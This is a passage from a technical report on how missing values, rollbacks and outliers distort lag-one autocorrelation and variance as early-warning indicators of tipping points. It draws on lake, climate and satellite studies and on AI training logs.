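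λ_Var = ½ log(1 − s²/V)

Researchers studying vegetation had treated close agreement between the two indicators as a reason to trust the method. Liu and colleagues prove that most of this agreement is automatic in a series without gaps.

The reason lies in s². Nobody observes the shocks directly, so analysts estimate them from what remains after subtracting the predicted value, X_{t+1} − AC1 × X_t. The estimate of s² therefore already contains AC1. Squaring these remainders and adding them up gives

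λ_Var = ½ log[1 − (N/(N − 1))(1 − AC1²) + (X₁² + AC1² X_N²)/((N − 1)V)]

where N is the number of values and X₁ and X_N are the first and last deviations from the mean. Apart from N, everything before the last term depends only on AC1. The last term depends on the two ends of the series, and mainly on the first value, because the square of AC1 shrinks the contribution of the last one. (This is less true near a tipping point. At an AC1 of 0.9, the last value has 81% of the weight of the first.)

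In a short series, λ_AC1 and λ_Var can disagree just because of where the record starts and stops. For example, the eight values 2, 3, 5, 6, 6, 5, 3, 2 have an AC1 of 0.5, so λ_AC1 is −0.69. The first and last values are both 2 below the mean, and V is 20/8, or 2.5, because this formula divides by N. That makes λ_Var −0.42. Without the end term, it would be −0.97.

In a long series, the end term becomes negligible and the two estimates converge, whatever process produced the data. Liu and colleagues confirmed the role of the first value by simulating 10,000 series of 1,000 values each. When they set the first value to zero, the pairs of estimates from all the series fell on a single curve. When they set it to one standard deviation from the mean, the two estimates were nearly equal. Neither change was related to the system's stability. The formula no longer holds when values are missing,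 and outliers push the two estimates apart.

A joint rise in AC1 and plain variance still contains more information than a rise in AC1 alone, because this result concerns λ_Var, which depends only on a ratio of variances. Liu and colleagues suggest a better way to check recovery-rate estimates, which is to compare them with how fast the system recovered after a large disturbance.

### The record in lakes and past climates

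Lakes should be a good test of the method, since biologists have monitored some for decades and understand why they change. In *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016) chose five lakes in Germany, the Netherlands, Estonia and the United States that had undergone sudden, lasting shifts. They analysed 16 series of measurements, such as water clarity and the quantity of algae, taken every two weeks or every month before the shifts. For each series they computed AC1, the standard deviation, skewness (how lopsided the values are) and the strength of slow fluctuations relative to fast ones.

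AC1 rose before the shift in 10 of the 16 series and the standard deviation rose in 9, but both rose in only 5. If the two were unrelated, we would expect both to rise in 5 or 6 series. At least one of the four indicators changed in the predicted direction in 14 series, sometimes years in advance, but chance could produce the same count. The measure of slow fluctuations rose in exactly the same series as AC1, so there were only three separate indicators, and three coin tosses per series would on average give at least one success in 14 of 16 series.

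Gsell and colleagues also tested each of the 64 trends against surrogate data over a range of window lengths, and only three were significant at more than half of those lengths. They had no comparable lakes without a shift, so they could not measure how often the indicators rise when no shift occurs.

Sparse sampling may explain some of the failures. Algae reproduce within days, so a monthly average merges several generations, though Gsell and colleagues found no link between the sampling interval and success. They knew the lakes well but may still have measured quantities that barely reflect the part of the ecosystem losing stability. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* notes that autocorrelation gives no warning in that case. Gsell and colleagues concluded that the indicators are useful only in systems that people already understand well, and nobody yet understands the abrupt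 shifts in AI metrics as well as ecologists understand these lakes.

Older records give similarly mixed results. *Learning from the past* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) examined 12 abrupt transitions: seven in which parts of the Mediterranean lost their oxygen, two endings of ice ages, and three changes in building activity among the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest. Variance rose before nine of them and AC1 before seven. Twelve coin tosses would give six heads on average, and nine or more about 7% of the time.

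The most disputed record comes from Greenland's ice, which preserves a series of rapid warmings during the last ice age called Dansgaard-Oeschger events. Several groups have found early warnings before some of these events, while others have found none. Sørbye and colleagues tested 17 events and found no convincing rise in memory before any of them. Two earlier studies reported a significant rise in AC1 before five of the events, but both assumed that the random shocks had constant strength. When Sørbye and colleagues changed one of those methods to let the strength vary, only one result remained significant. It came from a record of 70 values, and they considered it spurious. Many of the other records are also short, so the tests could have missed a real signal.

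### Statistical and learned alternatives

Sørbye and colleagues designed their test for series with long memory, in which correlations fade more slowly than in an AR(1) process. If AC1 is 0.5, the correlation between values ten steps apart is about 0.001 in an AR(1) process, but it might still be substantial in a long-memory series. The Hurst exponent, H, measures this persistence on a scale where 0.5 means no memory and values near 1 mean very strong memory.

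Their model treats the logged series as a mixture of two noises with different exponents, H₁ and H₂, and shifts the weight steadily from the first to the second. Fitting it to the data gives a probability that H₂ is greater than H₁, meaning that memory has grown. The test raises an alarm when this probability exceeds 95%. It needs no moving window, accepts unevenly spaced readings and estimates drift and memory together.

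To measure error rates, Sørbye and colleagues simulated 2,000 series of each length with random values of H₁ and H₂. They compared their test with the usual approach of estimating H in moving windows and calculating Kendall's τ.

| Values in series | Rises detected, new test | Rises detected, moving windows | False alarms, new test | False alarms, moving windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 18% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
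| 500 | 53% | 31% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 43% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The new test did better than the competing method at every series length but still missed a third of the rises in series of 1,000 values, partly because many of the rises were small. The false-alarm rates look lower than they would be in practice, because memory was falling rather than constant in nearly all the series without a rise. The simulated data also came from the same model the test assumes, which favours the test. The competing method tracked H, so the comparison does not show how AC1 or variance would have done.

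Other researchers train classifiers to recognize an approaching transition. Ma and colleagues trained theirs on past transitions in the same system. Because there were only a few, they generated thousands of surrogates from the data shortly before each transition and from quieter periods, and trained the classifiers to tell the two kinds apart. The classifiers did better than variance and AC1 on four of six datasets. AC1 did better on one sediment core, and the two tied on beating clusters of chick heart cells. The expected direction of change also needs checking. In the heart cells, AC1 falls before the transition instead of rising, because the beats begin to alternate between two patterns at the transition.

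This approach doesn't assume any particular type of tipping point, but it does assume that the next transition will resemble earlier ones. A developer with logs from many similar training runs might be able to use it. It would help little with a kind of shift that has never happened before.

*In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) introduced TipPFN, which is meant to work on systems it has never seen. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Sevinchan and colleagues trained it on about a million simulated tasks to estimate how close a system is to its tipping point. A user can give it the new series alone or add "context", meaning recordings of earlier episodes from the same system.

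They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen series that is about to tip gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen one that is not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows results for some of the 15 datasets and the average over all 15.

| Dataset | Trend in variance | TipPFN, no context | TipPFN, two earlier episodes |
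|---|---|---|---|
| Harvested population (simulated) | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Atlantic circulation, slow change (simulated) | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Atlantic circulation, rapid change (simulated) | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Epileptic seizures | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Water fleas losing their food supply | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Pressure in a combustion chamber | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

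The trend in variance did very well on the two simulated systems that slowly approach a fold, which is the situation the theory describes. Elsewhere it was often close to guessing. When the Atlantic circulation collapsed because conditions changed too fast, both the trend in variance and TipPFN without context did worse than guessing. The windows were also short, at most 128 values for TipPFN, which makes variance hard to estimate.

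Most of TipPFN's advantage comes from the earlier episodes, which the variance method did not receive. Without them, TipPFN averages 0.68 and the variance method 0.57. Adding earlier episodes does not always help. On seizures, one episode lowered TipPFN's score to 0.36, and a second raised it to 0.82. Sevinchan and colleagues' main comparison leaves out lag-one autocorrelation, and none of the 15 datasets comes from the training or use of AI systems.

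An AUROC is also a poor guide to how a live alarm would perform, because it averages over all thresholds. A method with an AUROC of 0.86 could still miss many transitions at a threshold high enough to make false alarms rare.

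## What missing values do to the two statistics

The calculations so far assume a complete log, but most real logs have gaps, or time steps without a recorded value. A logging server may drop out, an evaluation may fail, or engineers may skip a faulty batch of data. Random gaps mostly make variance and AC1 less precise. Filling them carelessly can do more harm, especially if gaps become more common during the run. The hardest gaps to deal with are those caused by the event the analyst wants to predict.

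### One missing value removes two pairs

Suppose the fourth value is missing from the series 2, 3, 5, 6, 6, 5, 3, 2. The variance loses one of its eight squared deviations, but AC1 loses two of its seven products, because the missing value was paired with both the 5 before it and the 6 after it.

In a log of 1,000 values with 20% missing at random, 800 values remain for calculating the variance. AC1 needs pairs of consecutive values, and the probability that both values in a pair are present is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so about 640 of the original 999 pairs remain. The number of pairs lost also depends on how the gaps are arranged. A single outage of 200 steps in the middle of the log removes 201 pairs, while 200 isolated gaps remove 400.

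Gaps also make the recovery rates estimated from AC1 and from variance disagree, though the two otherwise agree almost automatically. In *Data gaps and outliers distort critical-slowing-down-based resilience indicators*, the journal version of the study that derived the formula, Liu, Morr and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the agreement disappears. They simulated 10,000 AR(1) series of 1,000 values each, deleted 1%, 10% or 20% of the values at random, and calculated both estimates from the rest.

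Even 1% of missing values visibly weakened the correlation between the two estimates. At 20% the correlation was much weaker, and the first value of the series hardly mattered any more. The estimate from variance suffered more because it uses both the variance and AC1, which are calculated from different subsets of the data. Simple adjustments to those subsets did not solve the problem.

These simulations are a severe case because the series had an AC1 of only 0.14. The variance-based estimate depends on how far the ratio s²/V lies below 1, and at that AC1 the ratio is 0.98. An error of 1% in the ratio can therefore move the estimated λ from −2 to about −2.4. With an AC1 of 0.5, the same error would change λ by only about 2%. The loss of agreement matters mainly to analysts who read disagreement between the estimates as a sign that the theory does not fit their system, since agreement gave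 little information about stability anyway.

### Missing data that looked like an ecological difference

Ecologists had made that inference about forests. *Reliability of vegetation resilience estimates depends on biomass density* (Smith and Boers, 2023) compared the two recovery-rate estimates at 10,000 locations for each natural land-cover type, using records from MODIS, a satellite instrument that measures vegetation from reflected light. The estimates agreed well in shrublands and poorly in dense forests. Smith and Boers concluded that the method was unreliable in dense forests, where the satellite signal saturates and barely responds to further changes in the vegetation.

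Liu and colleagues offered a simpler explanation: wet regions have more clouds as well as more trees. In one of the MODIS records, 1.6% of the values were missing for closed shrublands and 66% for evergreen broadleaf forests. To isolate the effect of the gaps, they simulated 10,000 AR(1) series for each land-cover type, all with an AC1 of 0.37, and deleted the same share of values as was missing from the satellite data. The simulated forests and shrublands had identical dynamics, yet the agreement between the two estimates varied across land-cover types in much the same way as in the real records, for all five vegetation measures they examined.

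This shows that gaps alone can produce most of the pattern, but it does not rule out a contribution from saturation, which affects many of the same places. Likewise, if the logs of one AI training run have more gaps than those of another, a difference between their indicators may come from the logging rather than the models.

In Smith and Boers's simulations, gaps of up to nine months a year made AC1 and variance more scattered but did not push either systematically up or down. This is compatible with the previous finding, because each statistic can be right on average while individual estimates become noisier and diverge from each other. But the average stays right only if the analyst leaves the gaps empty and calculates AC1 from values that were adjacent in time.

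### The same gaps handled in different ways

For example, an AR(1) series might have an AC1 of 0.5, a variance of 1 and every fifth value missing, so that its log goes from value 4 straight to value 6. In an AR(1) process, values k steps apart have a correlation of AC1 to the power k, so values 4 and 6 have a correlation of 0.5² = 0.25.

Using only true neighbours gives three pairs in each cycle, each with a correlation of 0.5, so the estimate is correct. Deleting the empty rows adds a false pair, values 4 and 6, with a correlation of 0.25. The average correlation is then (3 × 0.5 + 0.25)/4, or about 0.44.

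Another common method is to carry the last value forward, so that value 4 appears twice. The copy has a correlation of 1 with the original and 0.25 with value 6, so the average over all five pairs is (3 × 0.5 + 1 + 0.25)/5 = 0.55.

Linear interpolation fills the gap with the midpoint of values 4 and 6. Smith, Morr and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating the Resilience of Non-Stationary Systems* that interpolation raises autocorrelation by construction. The midpoint's covariance with each neighbour is (1 + 0.25)/2, or 0.625, compared with 0.5 for a genuine value. Its variance is also 0.625, which is lower than that of a genuine value. Across the whole series, the average covariance is 0.55 and the variance is 0.925, so AC1 is 0.55/0.925, or about 0.59.

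| Treatment of the gap | Covariance of neighbours | Variance | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only true neighbours | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Delete the empty rows | 0.44 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Carry the last value forward | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Interpolate linearly | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Insert the mean of the series | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The last row also shows the effect of an easy programming mistake. Software may divide the sum of the products of the surviving pairs by the sum of squares of all surviving values, without adjusting for there being fewer pairs than values. The result is (3 × 0.5)/4, or 0.38, the same as if every gap had been filled with the mean.

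In a window of 2,000 values, the random error of AC1 is about 0.02, so the bias from interpolation is four to five times as large. A longer log reduces the random error but not the bias.

### When the gap rate changes during a run

A constant bias shifts every window equally and creates no trend, but when the gap rate changes, the bias changes with it and creates one. The table shows the expected AC1 for the same series as isolated gaps become more frequent, while the true AC1 stays at 0.5.

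| Missing values | True neighbours | Rows deleted | Carried forward | Interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Every tenth | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Every fifth | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Every third | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Every second | no pairs left | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

If a logging system gets steadily less reliable and the analyst interpolates the missing values, AC1 rises as if the system were approaching a tipping point. Variance falls at the same time, to 0.81 in the bottom row, which helps the analyst recognise the artefact. Carrying values forward leaves the variance unchanged on average, so the analyst can't use a fall in variance to detect the artefact.

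Deleting rows with missing values can hide a loss of stability. Suppose the true AC1 rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while the log goes from complete to missing every third value. After deletion, the remaining values have an AC1 of (0.6 + 0.36)/2, or 0.48, so the indicator falls slightly even though recovery has slowed.

The number of values in each window is therefore worth plotting next to the indicators. Smith and Boers did this for the satellite data before interpreting any trend, and found that the number of values in a five-year window changed by only about 0.1 per decade.

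The amount of data can also change without leaving a visible gap, when each entry averages a varying number of measurements. *Uncertainties in critical slowing down indicators of observation-based fingerprints* (Ben-Yami, Skiba and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in sea-surface temperatures since 1850. Later monthly values average many more measurements than early ones, so they contain less noise. This is probably why the variance of an index of the Atlantic overturning circulation fell markedly until the 1950s in all three datasets the paper examines.

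Training logs can change in the same way. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a small language model over 80,957 steps. The amount of text per step increased twice, and the second increase doubled it for the last tenth of the training data. A loss averaged over twice as much independent text has half the sampling variance, so variance in this log should drop at that point and AC1 should probably rise, as with a less noisy sensor.

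### Logging intervals and downsampled curves

Logging every tenth step leaves nine of every ten values missing in a regular pattern. This does not change the variance of an AR(1) process, but it lowers AC1, as the earlier comparison of sampling intervals showed. *Evaluating the performance of multivariate indicators of resilience loss* likewise reports that, in simulated transitions, lower data resolution weakened all the indicators based on autocorrelation, while those based on variance remained strong.

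One log can contain metrics recorded at different intervals. Donaghy and colleagues recorded the training loss at every step and the sizes of the model's parameters every 100 steps, so the AC1 values of the two series are not comparable. A developer may also change a metric's interval partway through a run, perhaps to save storage.

For a pure AR(1) process, AC1 at an interval of one step is the tenth root of its value at an interval of ten, so 0.90 becomes 0.99. This correction does not work for other processes. Suppose half of a metric's variance is measurement noise, independent from one reading to the next, and the other half comes from a process with an AC1 of 0.99 per step. The metric's AC1 would be 0.495 at an interval of one step and 0.452 at an interval of ten. The tenth root of 0.452 is 0.92, so the corrected log would show a large jump in AC1 where the interval changed, even though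 the system had not changed.

Minibatches add a lot of this kind of noise to training loss. Keeping only every tenth value in the densely logged part is safer, because the whole series then has the same interval. This discards data but gives a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.452 throughout.

Curves from a dashboard need more care, because dashboards often reduce a long run to a fixed number of points, either by selecting single values or by averaging over each stretch. For a series with a variance of 1 and an AC1 of 0.9, selecting every tenth value gives a variance of 1 and an AC1 of 0.35. Averaging over blocks of ten gives a variance of 0.73 and an AC1 of 0.52.

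The number of steps each point represents also grows as the run continues. If a dashboard always shows 1,000 points, each represents 45 steps when the run has reached step 45,000, and 450 steps at step 450,000. Two downloads of the same early part of the run, made at different times, would give different indicators. An analyst should use the raw log, or at least find out how the software reduced it.

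### Gaps that depend on the event

In AI training, gaps are often related to the values that would have filled them, because both software and engineers react to bad values. The discussion so far has assumed no such link.

In a small, well-documented example from Donaghy and colleagues, the software skips five training steps whenever the gradient norm, the overall size of the update computed from a minibatch, exceeds 5. Depending on what the software records, a skipped step leaves either a gap or an entry for a model that has not changed. The norm exceeded 5 only twice, at steps 1,782 and 43,737, so ten steps were skipped. Ten missing values out of 80,957 would be negligible if they were random, but these ten follow the most unusual minibatches of the run, so they are the steps that anyone studying such disturbances would want to see.

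Losing high values also makes growing fluctuations look smaller. Suppose a metric follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and the log loses every value more than 2 above the mean. About 2% of the values disappear, and the rest have a variance of 0.89. If the true variance quadruples and the cut-off stays the same, the log loses 16% of its values, and the rest have a variance of 2.5. The measured variance therefore rises less than threefold, and the log loses more data as the system becomes less stable.

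A model that has begun to repeat itself endlessly may hit a time limit, so that the testing software records no score. If most of the missing scores would have been low, the remaining ones are too high on average and vary too little. A crash can also remove values, because software that saves its log in batches may lose the last entries before the crash, where a warning would be strongest.

Rollbacks can remove the event itself from a cleaned log. The replayed steps replace the old ones, which form an erased branch. The cleaned log contains only the accepted trajectory, the chain of segments that led to the final model. Its step numbers are continuous, so a check for missing values doesn't detect the removal.

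*K2-Horizon* is unusual in reporting both histories. It counts spike episodes, periods in which the loss rose far above its recent level. Phase 1 of the largest model's main training lasted 210,000 steps and had 83 episodes on the accepted trajectory and 184 on erased branches. Phase 2 lasted 240,000 steps and had 71 episodes on the accepted trajectory and 38 on erased branches. The cleaned log therefore omits 69% of the episodes in phase 1 and 35% of those in phase 2.

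The cleaned log also understates how much stability improved between the phases. On the accepted trajectory, the rate fell by a quarter, from about 40 to 30 episodes per 100,000 steps. With the erased branches included, it fell by almost two thirds, from about 127 to 45.

These totals overstate the number of separate problems because each replay of the same steps is counted again. Near step 199,555, for example, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the run resumed from step 199,500. Of the next six attempts to get past step 199,538, five produced another spike within a few steps of it. Going back to step 196,000 removed that spike, but others appeared later. The run then resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it past them. A count of independent failures would treat such a cluster as one or a few events.

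The missing episodes are also not a random sample, because an automatic monitor rewinds the run when the loss stays high for ten steps in a row. The spikes left in the accepted trajectory are therefore mostly those that passed quickly. Of the 40 rewinds that took the largest model back past its latest checkpoint, 35 followed a spike episode.

Removing erased branches from the log can make a successful early warning look like a failure. For example, the long spike at step 84,114 lies on a branch that the rollback to step 82,001 erased. If an indicator had risen before step 82,000, the cleaned log would still contain the rise but not the spike after it, so an analyst would count a false alarm.

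The share of erased episodes was 21% for the model with 7 billion parameters and less than 10% for the other four smaller models, so a cleaned log is a much better record of some runs than of others.

### Estimating AC1 without filling the gaps

The simplest remedy is to calculate AC1 only from pairs exactly one step apart, averaging over the available pairs. This requires a time stamp or step number for every entry, and the software must not remove empty rows. In the example with every fifth value missing, three fifths of the pairs remain, which makes the random error about 29% larger, a small increase given that the method removes the bias. The method fails when few such pairs remain, and none remain when every second value is missing.

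A likelihood method can also use the pairs that lie on either side of a gap. In an AR(1) process with variance V, the next reading after k steps has an expected value of a^k times the last one, and varies around it with a variance of

V(1 − a^(2k))

The method chooses the a and V that make the observed readings most probable. In the example, where a is 0.5 and V is 1, a prediction one step ahead has an error variance of 0.75, and a prediction across one missing value has an error variance of 0.94, so pairs around gaps count for less. Even if every second value is missing, the remaining values have a correlation of 0.25, which implies that a is either 0.5 or −0.5. If the series is known not to zigzag, a must be 0.5.

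A Kalman filter does this calculation efficiently. It predicts each reading from the earlier ones and corrects the prediction when the reading arrives. During a gap, it predicts without correcting. It can also treat each reading as the true state plus measurement noise, which solves the problem that made the simple correction for logging intervals fail. However, it requires a stronger assumption, because its estimates are only as good as the AR(1) model behind them.

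Smith and colleagues propose a simpler method based on regression. For each pair of successive readings, they divide the change by the time between them, then measure how strongly this rate of change depends on the current value. A strong pull back towards equilibrium means fast recovery. The same regression can include a trend or a seasonal cycle, so the method doesn't require detrending the data first.

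Long intervals make recovery look slower than it is, because a system that has already returned to equilibrium cannot move any closer. Smith and colleagues correct for this using the average interval in each window. In the example with every fifth value missing, their correction gives an AC1 of 0.494, compared with the true value of 0.5. The small remaining error grows as the intervals become more uneven.

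The correction changed the results for the Greenland ice core, where the time between samples varies strongly in the deeper layers. The uncorrected regression seemed to show recovery slowing before many of the abrupt warmings of the last ice age. After the correction, the declines in recovery rate were smaller and no longer consistent from one event to the next, so some apparent warnings in that disputed record may have come from the spacing of the samples.

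Researchers disagree about whether to fill gaps. Liu and colleagues suggest that robust filling methods may be the best way to restore agreement between the two recovery-rate estimates. They warn against linear interpolation, however, and are unsure whether newer AI-based reconstructions preserve the dynamics. Smith and Boers consider filling unnecessary if the record is long enough. Smith and Boers's advice seems better for an early warning, because the trend in AC1 matters more than agreement between the two estimates.

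### Simulating the gaps

The significance test should include the gaps, however the analyst handles them. Ben-Yami and colleagues recommend deleting from each surrogate the same data points that are missing from the real record. If the analyst fills the gaps in the log, the surrogates need the same filling. A rise in AC1 that comes only from the changing gap rate will then appear in the surrogates too, so it will no longer make the log stand out from them.

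They applied this approach to the Atlantic because some published temperature and salinity records have gaps filled by elaborate procedures. One procedure fills them using earlier values and a long-term average, which could create false signs of slowing down. In some cases the procedures did create such signs. In parts of the North Atlantic, however, the increase remained significant after they allowed for the gaps, so missing data alone did not explain it.

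Copying the pattern of gaps into the surrogates works only if the gaps are unrelated to the values. If they depend on the values, the same rule has to create the gaps in the surrogates. A developer could simulate the rule in Donaghy and colleagues' software by generating a gradient norm along with the loss and skipping five steps whenever the norm exceeds 5. The rollbacks of *K2-Horizon* are harder to imitate, because engineers decided case by case how far to go back. For such runs, no statistical method is a good substitute for saving the erased branches and recording when and why each one ended.

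## What outliers do to the two statistics

A single outlier can outweigh all the other values in a log. Suppose a logging error turns the fourth value of the series 2, 3, 5, 6, 6, 5, 3, 2 into 60. The variance rises from 2.86 to 398, and AC1 drops from 0.5 to −0.10. In a longer series, a one-step outlier distorts both statistics less, but it still raises variance and lowers AC1. Several outlying values in a row can raise both, as an approaching tipping point would.

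### One extreme value among five hundred

Take a window of n values with variance V and AC1 a, and add A to one of them. The sum of squares grows by about A², so the variance grows by about A²/n. The outlier also enters two of the products that make up AC1, one with the value before it and one with the value after. These neighbours are as likely to lie below the mean as above it, so on average the two products add nothing. The numerator of AC1 stays the same while the denominator grows:

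variance = V + A²/n

AC1 = aV / (V + A²/n)

The outlier also shifts the mean, but the effect is negligible when n is large.

If a window of 500 values has a variance of 1 and an AC1 of 0.8, a single outlier of 10 raises the variance to 1.2 and lowers AC1 to 0.67. In a window of 50 values, the same outlier would raise the variance to 3 and lower AC1 to 0.27. In a window of 5,000, it would hardly change either statistic.

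A drop of this size can hide a real warning. If recovery slows until the true AC1 is 0.9 and the shocks stay the same, the variance rises to about 1.9. One outlier of 10 in that window lowers the measured AC1 to 0.81, barely above its starting value of 0.8.

Outliers of this size occur in training logs. *K2-Horizon* shows a single-step spike in which the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07, about 15 times its usual fluctuation. Training continued unaffected. In a window of 500 steps, that value would raise the variance by 45% and lower AC1 by almost a third.

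More data does not help if outliers keep arriving at the same rate. In *Robust estimation of the autocorrelation function via forward ratios*, Montañés and Ruiz (2026) simulated AR(1) series with an AC1 of 0.9 and scattered outliers of 5 standard deviations. The average estimate was 0.33 in series of 50 values and 0.37 in series of 200. Montañés and Ruiz state that one value in ten was an outlier, but the formula gives 0.26 at that rate. Their averages are much closer to the 0.40 it gives for one in twenty.

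### Excursions that last several steps

Now suppose that L consecutive values are all too high by A. The variance grows by about LA²/n. The L raised values form L − 1 neighbouring pairs, each of which adds A² to the sum of products, so AC1 becomes

AC1 = (aV + (L − 1)A²/n) / (V + LA²/n)

The table uses the same numbers as before.

| Steps the excursion lasts | Variance | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.80 |
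| 1 | 1.2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 0.92 |

A ten-step excursion triples the variance and raises AC1 to 0.87, although the system is as stable as before. If slower recovery alone had raised AC1 that far, the variance would have grown by less than 50%. The mismatch suggests an artefact but doesn't prove one, because variance also grew far more than the linear formula predicts in the harvested population that Scheffer and colleagues simulated.

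An excursion raises AC1 if it lasts longer than 1/(1 − a) steps. This threshold is five steps when AC1 is 0.8, but if minibatch noise keeps the AC1 of a training loss at 0.2, a flat excursion of two steps is enough. In the first phase of the largest *K2-Horizon* model, half of the spike episodes lasted four steps or fewer, and the median episode peaked at about 17 times the usual fluctuation. A spike that held this height for four steps would more than triple the variance in a window of 500 steps and raise AC1 from 0.2 to 0.58.

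Real disturbances usually fade instead of ending abruptly. If each value of the excursion is a fixed fraction of the one before, the excursion pulls AC1 towards that fraction. A system that recovers from a large shock at its usual pace multiplies the deviation by *a* at every step, so AC1 stays near *a* and only the variance rises. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* similarly observes that a one-off event such as a severe drought is more likely to raise variance than autocorrelation. Requiring both indicators to rise therefore protects well against single faulty values and ordinary shocks, but offers little protection against long excursions.

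Fading outliers can also create autocorrelation where there was none. Montañés and Ruiz added outliers to white noise and applied a standard test for autocorrelation that should give a false positive 5% of the time. With isolated outliers of 5 standard deviations, the rate was 6% in series of 200 values. When each outlier instead faded by half at every step, the rate rose with the length of the series, from 21% for 50 values to 84% for 200.

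### The plateau in a moving window

A single outlier changes both statistics for as long as it stays in the moving window. With windows of 500 values, the variance jumps from 1 to 1.2 when the outlier enters, stays high for 500 steps, and drops back when the outlier leaves. AC1 falls and recovers at the same two steps.

Critical slowing down should produce a more gradual rise than the plateau caused by a single outlier. An analyst can check a suspicious plateau by halving the window length. If one value caused the plateau, the plateau becomes half as wide and, for variance, twice as high.

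Some plots place each indicator value at the middle of its window, so the plateau begins 250 steps before the outlier that caused it. If the outlier is the first value of an abrupt shift, the plot seems to show an early warning that nobody could have seen at the time.

An outlier can produce a sizable Kendall's τ without a gradual trend. If it enters halfway through the sequence of windows and stays until the end, about half of all pairs compare a window without it to a later one with it. If variance rises in all those pairs and the other pairs cancel out, τ is about 0.5. If AC1 falls in all those pairs and the others cancel out, its τ is about −0.5. Surrogates from an ARMA model with normally distributed shocks contain no such outliers, so they would make this τ look more unusual than it is.

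Detrending can add another distortion. An outlier of 10 raises a five-point moving average by 2 at the outlier and at the two points on each side. Subtracting the average leaves the outlier at 8 and the four neighbouring points 2 too low, which pulls AC1 towards −0.3. A running median avoids most of this because a single extreme value hardly moves it.

### Outliers that make a system look more stable

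Liu and colleagues tested the effect of outliers on simulated series like those they used for gaps, again with an AC1 of 0.14. They deleted 5% of the values at random and turned another 5% into outliers, some high and some low. The smallest outliers lay 3 to 4 standard deviations from the mean and the largest 6 to 7.

Larger outliers pushed λ_AC1, the estimate based on AC1, further below the true value. This made the simulated systems seem to recover faster than they did, which Liu and colleagues caution could delay a warning. By the same arithmetic as before, the largest outliers triple the variance and reduce AC1 from 0.14 to about 0.04, which moves λ_AC1 from −2 to about −3.2.

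Outliers inflate raw variance, but the variance-based estimate, λ_Var, stayed nearly constant because it depends on s²/V, the variance of the shocks divided by the variance of the series. An isolated outlier lies far from the mean and is poorly predicted by the AR(1) model, so it raises both s² and V and leaves their ratio almost unchanged. Outliers can therefore make raw variance rise as if the system were losing stability, with little change in λ_Var.

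This steadiness probably offers less protection than it seems to. In a long series without gaps, λ_Var and λ_AC1 are nearly equal whatever the data, so an outlier that biases one must bias the other. In the example with one outlier among 500 values, both move from about −0.22 to about −0.41. In the simulations, the gaps probably let the two estimates differ, because at such a low AC1 small errors in s²/V change λ_Var a lot. Outliers make these errors larger, and λ_Var may have stayed near −2 because it mostly reflected these errors.

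Liu and colleagues found signs of the same bias in satellite records of vegetation. They measured outliers by kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are common. Median kurtosis was 3.8 in closed shrublands and 7.2 in evergreen broadleaf forests. They then simulated both land-cover types with the same AC1, copying only the gaps and the kurtosis from the real records. The two estimates agreed on average for the simulated shrublands, but in the simulated forests λ_AC1 was too low, as in the real data. Tropical forests may therefore be less resilient than their AC1 suggests.

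Outliers that become more or less common over time create a trend in both statistics. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes a predecessor of the K2-Horizon models, reports that the vast majority of loss spikes occurred in the first 40% of training. If most of these spikes lasted only one step, they would lower AC1 early in the run, and AC1 would then rise simply because spikes became rarer. Variance would fall over the same period, which would help an analyst recognise the cause.

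### Estimates that extreme values barely affect

The median absolute deviation (MAD) measures spread as the median distance of the values from their median, without squaring. The eight values at the start of this section have a median of 4 and a MAD of 1.5, whether the fourth value is 6 or 60. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution.

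With normally distributed data, however, the MAD needs about 2.7 times as many values as the standard deviation to be equally precise. It also doesn't reflect genuine changes that affect only the extremes. If the first sign of a system's weakness is occasional large swings, the standard deviation may rise while the MAD stays flat.

In 2000, Ma and Genton proposed estimating AC1 from the sums and differences of neighbouring values. When neighbours are alike, their sums vary a lot and their differences vary little. For a series with a variance of 1 and an AC1 of a, the sums have a variance of 2 + 2a and the differences have a variance of 2 − 2a. Subtracting the variance of the differences from that of the sums, then dividing by the total of the two, gives a. The method replaces both variances with a measure of spread that resists outliers. This measure is found by sorting the distances between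 all pairs of values and taking the one a quarter of the way up the list.

Another approach uses the ratio of each deviation to the one before it. In an AR(1) process these ratios centre on a, and a single outlier distorts only two of them, so an analyst can estimate a by taking their median. Montañés and Ruiz prefer to divide the smaller deviation of each pair by the larger, keep the sign, average the results and convert the average into an estimate of AC1. The table shows their average estimates for series of 200 values with a true AC1 of 0.9.

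| Method | No outliers | Outliers of 3 standard deviations | Outliers of 5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AC1 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Sums and differences | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Median of ratios | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
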